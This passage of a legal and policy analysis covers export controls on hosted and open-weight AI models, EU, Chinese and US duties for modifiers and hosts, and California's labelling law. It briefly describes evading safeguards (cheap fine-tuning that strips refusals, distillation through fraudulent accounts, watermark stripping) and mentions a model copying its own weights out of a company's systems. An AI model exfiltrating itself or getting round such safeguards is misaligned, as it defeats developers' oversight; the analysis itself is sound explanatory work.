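When someone in Paris uses Fable, they send a prompt and receive an answer, but the weights stay on the developer's servers. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. All three were still on the bureau's website in June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that BIS said in a 2016 rule that merely having potential access to technology is not a release.

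The House also seems to have thought that the existing rules did not cover remote access. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over such access. The bill would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power. But one chamber's vote in 2026 is only weak evidence of what a 2018 law means.

#### The case that it is

Export controls have long covered software and technical knowledge as well as physical goods. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless presents the government's argument that if officials believed foreigners could unlock dangerous cyber abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and settle the technical dispute later. This explains why the government might want the power to stop access, but not where the regulations grant it.

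Distillation provides a better legal argument, because it may eventually give a foreign laboratory with access to a hosted model much of what possessing the model would. *Harvard Law Review* counters that giving a foreigner inside the United States the machine-readable version of a program is not a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. This comparison helps Anthropic, but not decisively, because reconstructing source code is slow, whereas distillation can be quick and cheap.

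Rozenshtein also suggests that some of a model's answers may be controlled technology. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some tools for cyberattacks are controlled. Just Security argues similarly that a missile guidance schematic is as dangerous in a chat window as in a leaked document. But the June letter named the models, not any category of answer. A control on dangerous answers would justify blocking all foreign access only if the model's filters could not stop those answers, and Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether they could.

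#### The grounds in the letter

The letter cited as its legal grounds a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The regulation is a poor basis for the letter's requirement, which also covered civilians in other countries, such as a nurse in Canada.

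The wording of the rules better supports the argument that access is not an export. A court might still have sided with the government, because judges tend to uphold agencies' decisions on exports, a tendency Cremean (2025) examines in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. The government dropped the licence requirement a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide.

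### Why published weights are outside the rules

Under section 734.7 of the regulations, unclassified technology and software count as "published" once they are available to the public without restrictions on passing them on. Posting a file on a public website is enough. A published file is not "subject to" the regulations, so sending it abroad does not require an export licence.

Suppose two American companies have models that are equally good at hacking. One sells access through an API, and the other published its weights on a model hub on Monday. On Friday both receive a letter like Anthropic's. The company selling API access has to cut off its foreign customers, while the other can reply that the regulations no longer cover its weights. Foreigners who downloaded those weights during the week can keep using them either way.

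Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* describes how export controls were designed for items that move from one country to another, while with a hosted model only access crosses the border. Published weights do cross the border, but the exclusion removes them from the rules. Treating access as an export would therefore widen the difference in how the rules treat open and closed models, because published weights are excluded either way.

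*Harvard Law Review* suggests the exclusion might have exempted Anthropic too, because Fable was so widely available. That is difficult to reconcile with the company's better argument, that customers never received the model because they saw only its answers. If they never received it, Anthropic had not published it either.

A release licence that forbids users from sharing a model's weights seems to prevent those weights from counting as published. A model that anyone may download for research but not share could therefore be open-weight and still subject to export rules. In the EU, such a licence would also disqualify the developer from the open-source exemption.

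The exclusion also gives developers an awkward incentive to publish their weights. On a plain reading, a developer that needs an export licence for its closed model could end the requirement by publishing the model's weights. Anthropic would be unlikely to do this, because it would be giving away the product it sells. A company that earns its money from chips or advertising would lose less.

The Commerce Department could close the gap by amending the exclusion, as it did in 2020 for computer files that a machine can use directly to make a gun. The department kept those files subject to the export rules, even when someone posts them online, because of what people can do with them. It could make a similar argument about the weights of a model that can write working exploits, though people might already have copies by the time it amended the rule.

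### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration had tried to set general rules for exporting model weights with the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published in January 2025, a week before the administration left office. The rule controlled advanced chips and, for the first time, model weights. It added entry 4E091 to the control list for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains.

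The restrictions depended on the destination. Companies could not export the controlled weights to arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. In the rest of the world, only companies headquartered in the United States' closest partner countries could store the weights, and only in data centres with strict cyber, physical and personnel security. The rule was mainly meant to protect weights from theft and diversion, so it did not control answers sent through an API.

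Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes two exceptions to the licence requirement for exporting model weights. Open-weight models were exempt, however much computing went into training them. Closed models less powerful than the best open-weight ones were also exempt, even if their training took more than 10²⁶ operations. If a company had trained a closed model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and a rival then published the weights of a more powerful one, the company could export its own weights without the licence it had previously needed.

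The second exception makes sense if the control is meant to deny foreigners an ability, because banning the export of a weaker model achieves little when they can download a stronger one. But it also means that an open release in any country can loosen the American controls. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, objects that the rule covered only a narrow class of models and left out most open development.

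American cloud companies had a related duty under BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*. If one helped a foreign customer train a model whose weights the rule would control, it was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export them. If so, the company had to apply for any necessary licence or tell the customer to apply. The case was harder if the customer planned to publish the weights, because they would be private when training finished and exempt once they were online.

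The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025. *Harvard Law Review* says BIS rescinded it, while Mayer Brown describes a policy of not enforcing it. Both can be right if BIS announced the repeal but did not formally remove the text. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, also said in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the administration was not enforcing the earlier controls on models. He added that the Biden administration had generally exempted emerging technologies from deemed-export rules because it worried about the effect on American businesses.

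The following table compares the treatment of three ways in which a foreign user can get a model.

| What the foreign user gets | BIS practice just before June 2026 | AI Diffusion Rule | Letter of 12 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from a hosted closed model | Not an export | No control | Licence needed for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| A copy of closed weights | Probably an export, but no enforced control specific to weights | Licence needed above 10²⁶ operations, unless a stronger open-weight model existed | Licence needed for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
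| A download of published weights | Outside the regulations | Excluded | No effect |

Because the letter replaced a published threshold with a decision about one company, other developers could not tell when they might need a licence. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical features that worry it and add models that have them to a temporary category on its control list. Every developer would then know the standard, but the exclusion for published weights would still apply unless BIS changed it.

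### Published encryption source code

The US government has already tried to control the export of software that anyone can copy. In the early 1990s it treated strong encryption programs as munitions, so an American needed a licence to post one online. Officials worried that foreign governments and criminals would use encryption to hide their communications. Programmers answered that the mathematics was already public and that foreigners could write the same software.

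The State Department let people export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook with printed source code, without a licence, but required one for a floppy disk containing the same code. Philip Karn, an engineer, challenged the decision. In 1996 a federal judge in Washington rejected his claim, reasoning that the government was regulating what the disk could do, not the ideas on it.

In January 2000 the government largely stopped requiring licences for encryption source code that people had made public. Developers could post it without waiting for approval, as long as they sent officials a copy or its web address. Since 2021 they have had to do this only for non-standard encryption methods.

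A notice rule for weights would be a modest change to the present exclusion, requiring a developer to tell BIS where it had posted the weights of a highly capable model. Officials would not have to find the model themselves, but they could not refuse to allow publication, and they would have no head start over attackers unless the notice came before the weights were posted.

A competent programmer could rewrite an encryption program from a textbook, so keeping one file inside the United States achieved little. Rebuilding a frontier model from its published description, however, takes a great deal of computing. Controlling the first release of weights could therefore delay foreign users more than controlling encryption code did, at least until another developer published a comparable model.

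### The First Amendment argument

An exclusion in a regulation can be changed, but the constitution would still limit what replaced it. The argument that the government may not require a licence to publish weights has three premises:

1. Model weights are speech, or publishing them is.
2. A requirement to get permission before publishing speech is a prior restraint.
3. The First Amendment forbids prior restraints except in narrow circumstances and with strong safeguards.

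#### Whether weights are speech

The encryption cases give the first premise some support. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a graduate student, sued for the right to publish it. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled for him, two to one. The majority held that programmers use source code to exchange ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The court withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules first, and the rehearing never took place. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, and that decision still stands.

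Unlike source code, which programmers write and others can read, weights are billions of numbers that a training process produces and nobody can read as a statement. They look more like the machine-readable form of a program, and the *Bernstein* panel limited its ruling to source code. But researchers publish weights so that others can study and build on their work, and the Supreme Court has treated the spread of information as speech even when the information was sales data about doctors' prescriptions. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled.

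#### Whether a licence would be a prior restraint

If publishing weights is speech, a law that requires a developer to get an official's permission first looks like a prior restraint. A developer that publishes without permission breaks the law even if the official had no good reason to refuse.

The best reply to the free-speech objection is that the government would be regulating what a model does. In 2001 a federal appeals court in New York accepted that a program for copying protected DVDs was partly speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the law targeted the program's function. The same reasoning could support a licensing rule based on a model's ability to attack computers. The rule would be harder to defend if officials could also refuse a licence because they disliked the political opinions in the model's answers.

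#### Whether the government could justify one

Courts have sometimes allowed prior restraints when publication would endanger national security. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. A court might accept similar reasoning for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, but probably not for a model with the same abilities as ones people could already download.

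Vagle argues that any system for licensing weights should include the First Amendment's procedural protections, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. These would make the system less likely to fail if the government lost on that question, and would protect developers from arbitrary refusals in the meantime.

The Supreme Court listed the minimum protections that a film censorship system must include in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). The censor must decide within a short, fixed time. It must go to court and prove its case to keep a film off the screen, and the court must rule promptly. The *Bernstein* panel found the encryption rules deficient on similar grounds.

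If the June letter had restricted the publication of weights, it would have failed this test, because it had no end date and left objectors to sue the government rather than requiring the government to go to court. A lawful system might give officials two weeks to test a model and then require them to persuade a judge to block its release. That would be difficult if the evidence were classified, and two weeks might not be long enough to find every danger. But the constitution would probably still allow the government to require licences for the most dangerous releases if it wrote clear criteria and accepted quick court review.

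### Where export controls can still work

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that controls can still be useful after developers publish weights, "but only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a step that many users depend on and a government can restrict. A file that anyone can copy is a poor chokepoint, so controls have to apply to something scarcer.

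Chips are the obvious example. On the assumptions used earlier for the university, training a model with 10²⁶ operations takes about 6,700 chips running for 90 days. Running a finished model takes far fewer. If each of Kimi K2's trillion or so weights takes up one byte of memory, the model needs about 1,000 gigabytes:

1,000 ÷ 80 = 12.5

Holding a copy of the model therefore takes at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and running it takes some extra memory. A small group may still be able to run the current frontier model even if chip controls are strict enough to stop a foreign company from training the next one.

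Companies linked to China have used restricted chips through cloud services, according to American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls*. Under BIS's older opinions, neither renting a chip remotely nor sending a prompt to Fable is an export. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control remote access to items subject to the export regulations, which include advanced chips and possibly closed models, but not published weights. BIS could then stop a cloud company from renting controlled chips to a Chinese laboratory, but the bill would give it no new power over an open-weight model running on them.

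Export rules can also apply to the information users put into a model. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* warns American companies that using Chinese models can lead to violations. An engineer who pastes a controlled design into a chatbot on a server in China has sent the design to China, whereas it stays in the United States if the engineer runs downloaded weights on a machine in Ohio. An open-weight model can therefore be the safer choice for handling controlled designs, even though American officials have less control over the model itself.

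## Duties of those who modify, host or build on a model

After a developer releases a model, other companies may train it further, sell access to it or build products on it. EU law places duties on some of these companies, and China regulates anyone who offers a model to the public there. California's and New York's frontier AI laws bind only developers.

### The EU's one-third rule for modifiers

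The AI Act does not specify when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission normally counts a modifier as a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

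Suppose a developer trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Someone modifying it would become a provider if they used more than 10²⁵ further operations, which would cost about $4 million to $9 million on the assumptions used earlier for the university. A project the size of Thomson would use 2.5 × 10²³ operations, a fortieth of that threshold.

Modifiers often don't know how much computing power was used to train the original model. If they cannot estimate it, the Commission uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead.

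| Original model | The modifier becomes a provider above |
|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁵ |
| Systemic risk, computing unknown | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the estimate for Kimi K2 | 10²⁴ |
| No systemic risk, computing unknown | 3.3 × 10²² |

A modifier that lacks the figure can therefore become a provider much sooner. This is most likely with open-weight models whose developers do not publish their training details. A modifier of Mistral Large 4, which uses 52 billion parameters at each step, would reach the lowest threshold after training on about 107 billion tokens. The modifier would first have to know that the model does not pose systemic risk, and Mistral's documents do not include that information.

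The new provider must document only its changes, and its copyright policy and published data summary need to cover only the data it added. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. If the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, so the provider must notify the Commission and meet the safety duties in Article 55.

A customer that fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's API may not count as a modifier. The Commission decides case by case who made the change. One important factor is who controls the weights, and in this arrangement that is usually the original developer.

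The Commission justifies the relative threshold by pointing out that a larger model takes more computing to train on the same data. It also argues that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. This implies that the developer of a model with systemic risk should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, such as fine-tuning that removes safeguards with little computing. But neither the developer of a less powerful model nor someone who modifies it with little computing has a duty to assess systemic risk.

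The one-third threshold is the rule's main weakness, because removing safeguards takes far less than a third of the computing used to train the original model. The European Commission could still argue that such a change significantly affects systemic risk, since the threshold is only indicative. But the Commission says in its FAQ that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and it acknowledges in the guidelines that few modifications currently meet the test.

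The one-third test can also miss a model that passes the threshold for systemic risk. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations and another trains it further with 2 × 10²⁴. The total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ is enough for the presumption of systemic risk. But the first company's model is below the threshold, and the second company used only 22% as many operations as the first. Unless the Commission departs from its indicative test, neither company has safety duties for the finished model.

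### Later training in American law

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, according to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). Anyone who fine-tuned one of these models using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spending more than $10 million would have become the developer of a new covered model.

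The version in a California State Assembly analysis included the computing threshold but not the spending condition. At $3 per chip-hour and very high chip utilization, 3 × 10²⁵ operations would cost about $13 million. The spending condition would therefore have begun to exclude some of those who modify models once prices fell by about a quarter.

Below those figures, the bill left responsibility with the original developer. It defined "covered model derivatives" to include unmodified copies, copies combined with other software and some fine-tuned versions. The original developer had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor the derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. The developer's tests had to consider what other people might do to the model, including removing its safeguards.

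This was the bill's most demanding part for a developer planning to publish weights. It would not have been enough for the model to refuse dangerous requests if a stranger could undo the refusals for a few hundred dollars and the model then posed an unreasonable risk. The bill limited the duty to shut down a model to copies the developer controlled, so it did not require anyone to recall downloaded copies.

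The definition of derivatives was also badly drafted. Read literally, it covered a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would exclude the cheap fine-tuning that most worried the bill's supporters. The separate duty to test for modifications had no cost threshold.

California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act dropped the derivative clause. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), both count the original training and later modifications towards the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, the total includes computing used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes that a developer makes to a "preceding foundation model".

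This seems to cover modifiers, but the definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing that "the person has used, or intends to use". Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and another adds 2 × 10²⁵. The finished model passes 10²⁶, but neither company has used that much. A court could count the original training toward the second company's total, because the law's method of counting includes it, but the more natural reading is that neither company is a frontier developer.

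On that reading, the law also does not cover someone who fine-tunes a model already trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless their own training uses an enormous amount of compute. The proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would cover more modifiers because it expressly names them.

### Model hubs, clouds and hosts

If a developer uploads its model to another company's hub, the European Commission treats the developer, not the hub, as the provider. A third-party host that later sells access to the same weights is not normally a provider either, because it did not develop the model and "placing on the market" means supplying it in the EU for the first time.

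The AI Act also places duties on distributors, but it defines a distributor as someone who makes an AI system available. Bare weights are a model and become part of a system only when someone adds components such as a user interface. A host that sells plain API access to an unmodified model therefore has few duties under the Act. If it offers a chatbot under its own name, it becomes the provider of that system and must tell users they are talking to a machine.

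American frontier laws place no duties on hosts. But SB 1047, according to CSIS, would have required companies that supply computing power to check the identity of customers who bought enough of it to train a covered model.

General platform law still applies to hubs. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting service must let people report illegal material and can become liable if it knows about the material and leaves it up. These rules clearly apply to a model built to produce child sexual abuse images. It is less clear whether a model counts as illegal material merely because its developer failed to publish a training summary.

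In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of information someone else supplied. It probably protects a hub from many claims over weights that users upload, although it does not cover federal crimes or intellectual property claims. A host that runs a model has a weaker defence, because its own machines generate the answers.

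Hubs therefore set many of their own rules and can change them at any time. Hugging Face scans uploads for malware, removes models that break its content policy and lets developers require users to accept terms before downloading. In 2022 it disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that a YouTuber had trained on posts from an abusive internet forum. Civitai, a site for image models, banned models that imitate real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies.

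### Companies that build applications

Most companies that build on someone else's model never alter its weights. Under EU law they may still count as providers of AI systems, and their duties depend on what the system does rather than how much computing was used to train the model. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants will have to meet the rules for high-risk systems from December 2027, even if it runs a small open-weight model.

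Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes a new ban that applies to builders regardless of the model's size. From 2 December 2026, nobody may put a system on the EU market without reasonable safety measures to prevent it from making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Someone who adapts an open image model for a "nudifier" app would break this rule even if their changes fell far below the one-third threshold.

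A company that builds on a model can also inherit the duties of the model's developer. If the developer has clearly excluded the EU and another company builds the model into a product and sells it there, the European Commission treats that company as the model's provider. Tencent's licence for some of its Hunyuan models excludes the EU. A start-up in Berlin that used one of them anyway would breach the licence and might also have to document the model without having seen how it was trained.

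### China's filing rules

China's main rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, date from August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued them, and they apply to anyone who uses generative AI to serve the public in mainland China. If a service can influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. In practice, this requirement covers most public chatbots.

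The filing procedure is closer to clearance than to registration. The provider submits an assessment of its training data and the model's answers, along with test questions and a list of blocked keywords. Provincial officials can test the service before passing the application on, and the provider should not launch until the authorities accept it. The procedure applies to a service rather than to a set of weights. The regulator had listed 346 filed services by the end of March 2025.

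Anyone who modifies or hosts a model has the same duty as an original developer if they serve the mainland public. A company that only connects its app to an already filed model through an API can usually complete a shorter registration with the provincial office.

The measures expressly exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. Moonshot can therefore publish model weights on an American hub, or serve only customers abroad, without filing. It does have to file for its Kimi chatbot in China, so a company may need official approval to offer an app but not to release the weights.

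The main national rules that followed in 2025 and early 2026 did not close this gap. The labelling rules of September 2025 cover services and the platforms that carry their output. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, has a general article on AI that provides for research support and closer monitoring of risks, but it does not require developers to file before publishing weights.

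China's domestic rules may still affect the models that foreigners download. The Manhattan Institute reports that the US government's AI testing centre found DeepSeek models repeating four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did, even when testers ran downloaded weights and used English prompts. A developer that trains one model for both Chinese and foreign markets may build political restrictions into the weights. Chinese training data could also account for part of the result.

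### Anysphere's Composer 2

In March 2026 Anysphere, the San Francisco company that makes the coding tool Cursor, launched a model called Composer 2 without disclosing that it was built on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. Anysphere confirmed the connection after users found references to Kimi. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), Lee Robinson, a vice president at Anysphere, said that about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base model and the rest from Anysphere's own training.

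If that is right, Anysphere used three times as much computing as Moonshot did, which is nine times the EU's threshold for modifiers. Anysphere is then probably the provider of Composer 2 for European users, and would have to complete the paperwork for its modification and appoint an EU representative. The licence exemption does not apply because Composer 2 is closed.

The better argument seems to be that Anysphere's coding model is general-purpose, although no court has ruled on a similar argument. The Commission excludes models that perform only a narrow set of tasks competently, and Anysphere could argue that this exclusion covers its model. But the Commission counts code as text, and a coding agent has to understand instructions, plan work and use other software. Kimi K2.5 was also a general model before Anysphere retrained it.

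The model may even pose systemic risk under the Act. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with about 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations, and K2.5 is K2 with further training. If the base accounts for a quarter of the total, Composer 2 took at least:

4 × (3.0 × 10²⁴) = 1.2 × 10²⁵

That is slightly above the EU threshold, but Robinson's "quarter" is too rough to establish that the model crosses it. Composer 2.5, released in May, is a clearer case. It uses the same base, and handyai (2026), in *Model Drop*, reports that Anysphere's own training made up 85% of the total computing. The total would then be about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the threshold, and Anysphere would have to notify the Commission and meet the safety duties in Article 55.

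California and New York impose no frontier duties for the same model because its training compute is far below 10²⁶ operations. SB 1047 would not have covered it either, because the bill's fine-tuning clause applied only to models built on a base above that figure. China's measures would apply to Anysphere only if it offered Composer to the public in mainland China.

Anysphere did not name the base model at launch, which raised a separate question about Moonshot's release licence. In the forum thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a user quoted a clause that requires products with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to prominently display the name "Kimi K2.5". Anysphere had announced in November 2025 that its annualised revenue exceeded $1 billion, or about $83 million a month.

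By its wording, the clause requiring credit to Kimi applied to Anysphere. But The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that Anysphere got its commercial licence through the host Fireworks, and Moonshot called the arrangement an "authorized commercial partnership" in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. Whether Anysphere had to credit Kimi therefore depended on a private contract, which Moonshot did not claim Anysphere had broken.

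EU law gives the public a firmer basis for learning which model a product is built on. In its template for training summaries, the AI Office asks a modifier to name the original model, so Anysphere would have to disclose Kimi K2.5 whatever its contract allowed. Fireworks supplied the platform for training and running Composer 2 but would not be its provider, because it did not offer the model under its own name.

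### Models distilled without permission

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using its Claude models to train their own. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The exchanges came through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, many run by resellers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

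Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses, request data and information from other companies. It did not publish the underlying records, and it competes with the companies it accused. In September 2026 the National Security Agency and other American agencies also warned of "industrial-scale" distillation by Chinese firms, according to the Manhattan Institute. Their warning supports Anthropic's general claim but does not confirm its figures for each company.

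Distillation is not wrongful in itself. Anthropic acknowledges that developers routinely distil their own models, and Lichtenberg (2026) places the dispute in a long debate over where standard industry practice becomes fraud. Anthropic complains that the companies used false accounts, broke its terms of service and evaded its ban on customers in China. It could sue for breach of contract but, like American regulators, would have trouble collecting money from companies based in China.

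The resulting model has no special status under the rules for frontier developers. In the EU, its developer is an original provider, not a modifier, because it trained its own weights. It has the ordinary duties if the model is general-purpose. New York's original RAISE Act would have covered models distilled from a frontier model regardless of their own training compute, but the amendments removed that provision, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

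A rough calculation shows why thresholds based on computing miss this practice. Suppose each of Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges contained 10,000 tokens. Training a model of Kimi K2's size on all of them once would take:

6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (3.4 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 6.5 × 10²¹ operations

That is about 0.2% of the computing used to train K2. The European Commission also counts the computing used to generate private training data. Going by its wording, this should include the computing Anthropic's machines used to answer the questions. The distiller could only guess at that figure, because Anthropic does not publish the size of its models.

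The EU's training summary is more useful here. Its template requires developers to name any general-purpose models on the market that they used to generate training data, even if they release their own model under a free and open-source licence. A developer that distilled Claude without permission would have to admit it publicly or file an incomplete summary. The Commission could fine the developer for the omission, but would first need evidence such as Anthropic's.

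The developer of a distilled model does not have to reproduce the safeguards of the original model. Anthropic thinks those safeguards are unlikely to survive distillation. If they don't, publishing the weights would give everyone access to the model's abilities without the safeguards. The developer has to reduce those dangers only if the distilled model passes the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and an American host that offers the model has no such duty.

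### Leaked weights

Developers' duties to report leaked weights differ by jurisdiction. According to the European Commission, the EU duty to report stolen weights from a model with systemic risk also applies when the model copies its own weights out of the company's systems. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to report a theft or accidental release that increased the risk of critical harm. Its successor, SB 53, treats unauthorised access to weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so developers may not have to report it until someone is hurt.

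The weights of Meta's first LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, after the company had shared them with selected researchers. The largest version had 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.5 × 10²³ operations. Under today's EU rules it would be a general-purpose model well below the threshold for systemic risk, so Meta would not have to report a similar leak under Article 55.

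Someone who posts leaked weights has usually not developed the model, so they do not become its provider under the AI Act. They may still be liable for breaching a contract, stealing a trade secret or breaking into a computer. A host that sells access to the leaked model is not a provider either, unless it has modified the model enough to become one. The host's greater risk is a lawsuit from the model's owner.

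The owner can ask hubs to remove the file, as Meta did, but its legal grounds may be uncertain. Courts have not settled whether copyright protects weights, which a training process generates without a human author choosing the numbers. Trade secret law fits better at first, but the weights become harder to protect as a secret once thousands of strangers have downloaded them.

Removal also depends on whether the owner wants it. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a version of a Mistral model, which then appeared on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive confirmed where it came from and suggested, apparently as a joke, that the uploader credit Mistral.

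## Labels on AI-generated content when a model is licensed out or downloaded

California's AI Transparency Act requires developers of systems that generate images, video or sound to label the systems' output, and uses licences to extend this duty to a model's next user. A developer that learns a licensee has disabled the labels has to act. The EU and China instead place their main labelling duties on whoever offers the finished app or service, whatever the licence.

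### Visible and hidden labels

A visible label is one people can notice without software, such as a caption reading "AI-generated". A hidden label is meant for software to read, and can be either metadata (a record attached to the file) or a watermark (a pattern of tiny changes to the pixels or sound).

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), an analysis written for California's legislators, warns that screenshots, file compression and ordinary editing programs can strip a hidden watermark. People can also forge one. For example, someone could feed a genuine photograph into an image generator and get it back unaltered except for the watermark, which would make real evidence look fake.

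### California's law before and after September 2026

The legislature passed the Act in 2024 as SB 942. A second bill, AB 853, postponed the Act's start from 1 January to 2 August 2026 and added duties for other companies. At first the Act covered only providers whose generative system was publicly accessible in California and had more than one million monthly visitors or users.

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3* reproduces the original labelling rules. Providers had to offer users a visible label and put a hidden one in every image, video or audio file their systems created. The hidden label had to contain the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier. Providers also had to offer a free tool for checking whether a file came from their system.

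California's labelling rules have never applied to text, because the technology for marking it reliably is still immature, according to Mondaq's *From Disclosure To Detection*. Developers who publish a model that only writes text or code therefore have no labelling duty there.

Governor Newsom signed SB 1000 on 30 September 2026, less than two months after the Act took effect. It rewrote much of the Act, with immediate effect. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that the Act now covers anyone who produces a generative system that is publicly accessible in California, however few users it has. Systems designed mainly as assistive technology, such as synthetic voices for people who cannot speak, are exempt until 2029.

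The old user threshold worked poorly for open-weight models. A developer might have 200,000 visitors to its own website while millions of people used its model through other companies' apps, and it could not reliably count people who ran their own copies. Now a hobbyist who publishes an image model can have the same labelling duties as Google. SB 1000 reduces the burden by letting a provider rely on a third party's checking tool instead of building its own.

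SB 1000 also ended the duty to offer visible labels. The bill's author, Senator Josh Becker, argued that such labels lead people to assume that anything unlabelled is genuine. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, an advocacy group, objected that a visible label is the easiest way for a consumer to learn where content came from. Both points are sound, but people now see the information in a hidden label only if they use a checking tool or the site showing the content reads the label for them.

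### What happens when a licensee removes the label

Under the original Act, a provider that licensed its system to another company had to require by contract that the licensee keep the system's ability to add hidden labels. If the provider learned that the licensee had removed this ability, it had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee then had to stop using the system.

SB 1000 replaced automatic revocation with a longer procedure. The provider must tell licensees about their duties under the Act. If the provider knows that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours to end the licensee's permission or send a notice. A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to restore the labels or stop using the system, including any copies, and must report what it did. If the licensee doesn't do this, the provider reports it to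 the state's attorney general.

If a provider learned at 9 a.m. on a Monday that a licensed photo app had stopped labelling its images, the old rule required it to revoke the licence by 9 a.m. that Friday. The new rule lets the provider wait until Thursday to send a notice, and the app's owner then has until the following Monday to comply. This can take three days longer, but it lets the owner fix the fault and keep the product.

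The provider does not have to monitor licensees or investigate how they use the system, so a developer that never checks what happens to its weights will rarely have to act. But a duty to investigate would be hard to meet, because the developer would have to find strangers who run the model on their own machines. TechNet, which represents technology companies, thought even the June draft made developers do too much policing of others, and asked for duties that apply directly to licensees.

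### Revocation after a download

Revoking a licence works best against an identifiable business with customers. If the owner of the photo app ignores a notice, the developer can sue for breach of the licence and stop supplying updates. As enacted, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) also let government lawyers ask a court to stop a former licensee from using the system.

None of this disables a downloaded copy, and neither does an EU recall. If someone downloaded the weights from a hub without giving a name, the developer may have no identifiable licensee to notify.

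Standard open-source licences made the original rule even harder to follow. Apache 2.0, which Mistral uses for its smaller models, grants an irrevocable copyright licence and does not require licensees to keep a labelling function. A large provider could hardly have released an image model on those terms and also promised to revoke the licence within 96 hours. The committee's analysis presents the new wording as a way to fit common licensing practices. A developer can now send a notice instead of revoking the licence, so Apache's terms are less of an obstacle.

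A developer could instead write its own licence that forbids removing the labels. But the EU's open-source exemption requires a licence that allows modification, and it is uncertain whether a licence with such a ban would qualify. A developer that tightened its labelling terms for California could therefore lose the exemption in Europe.

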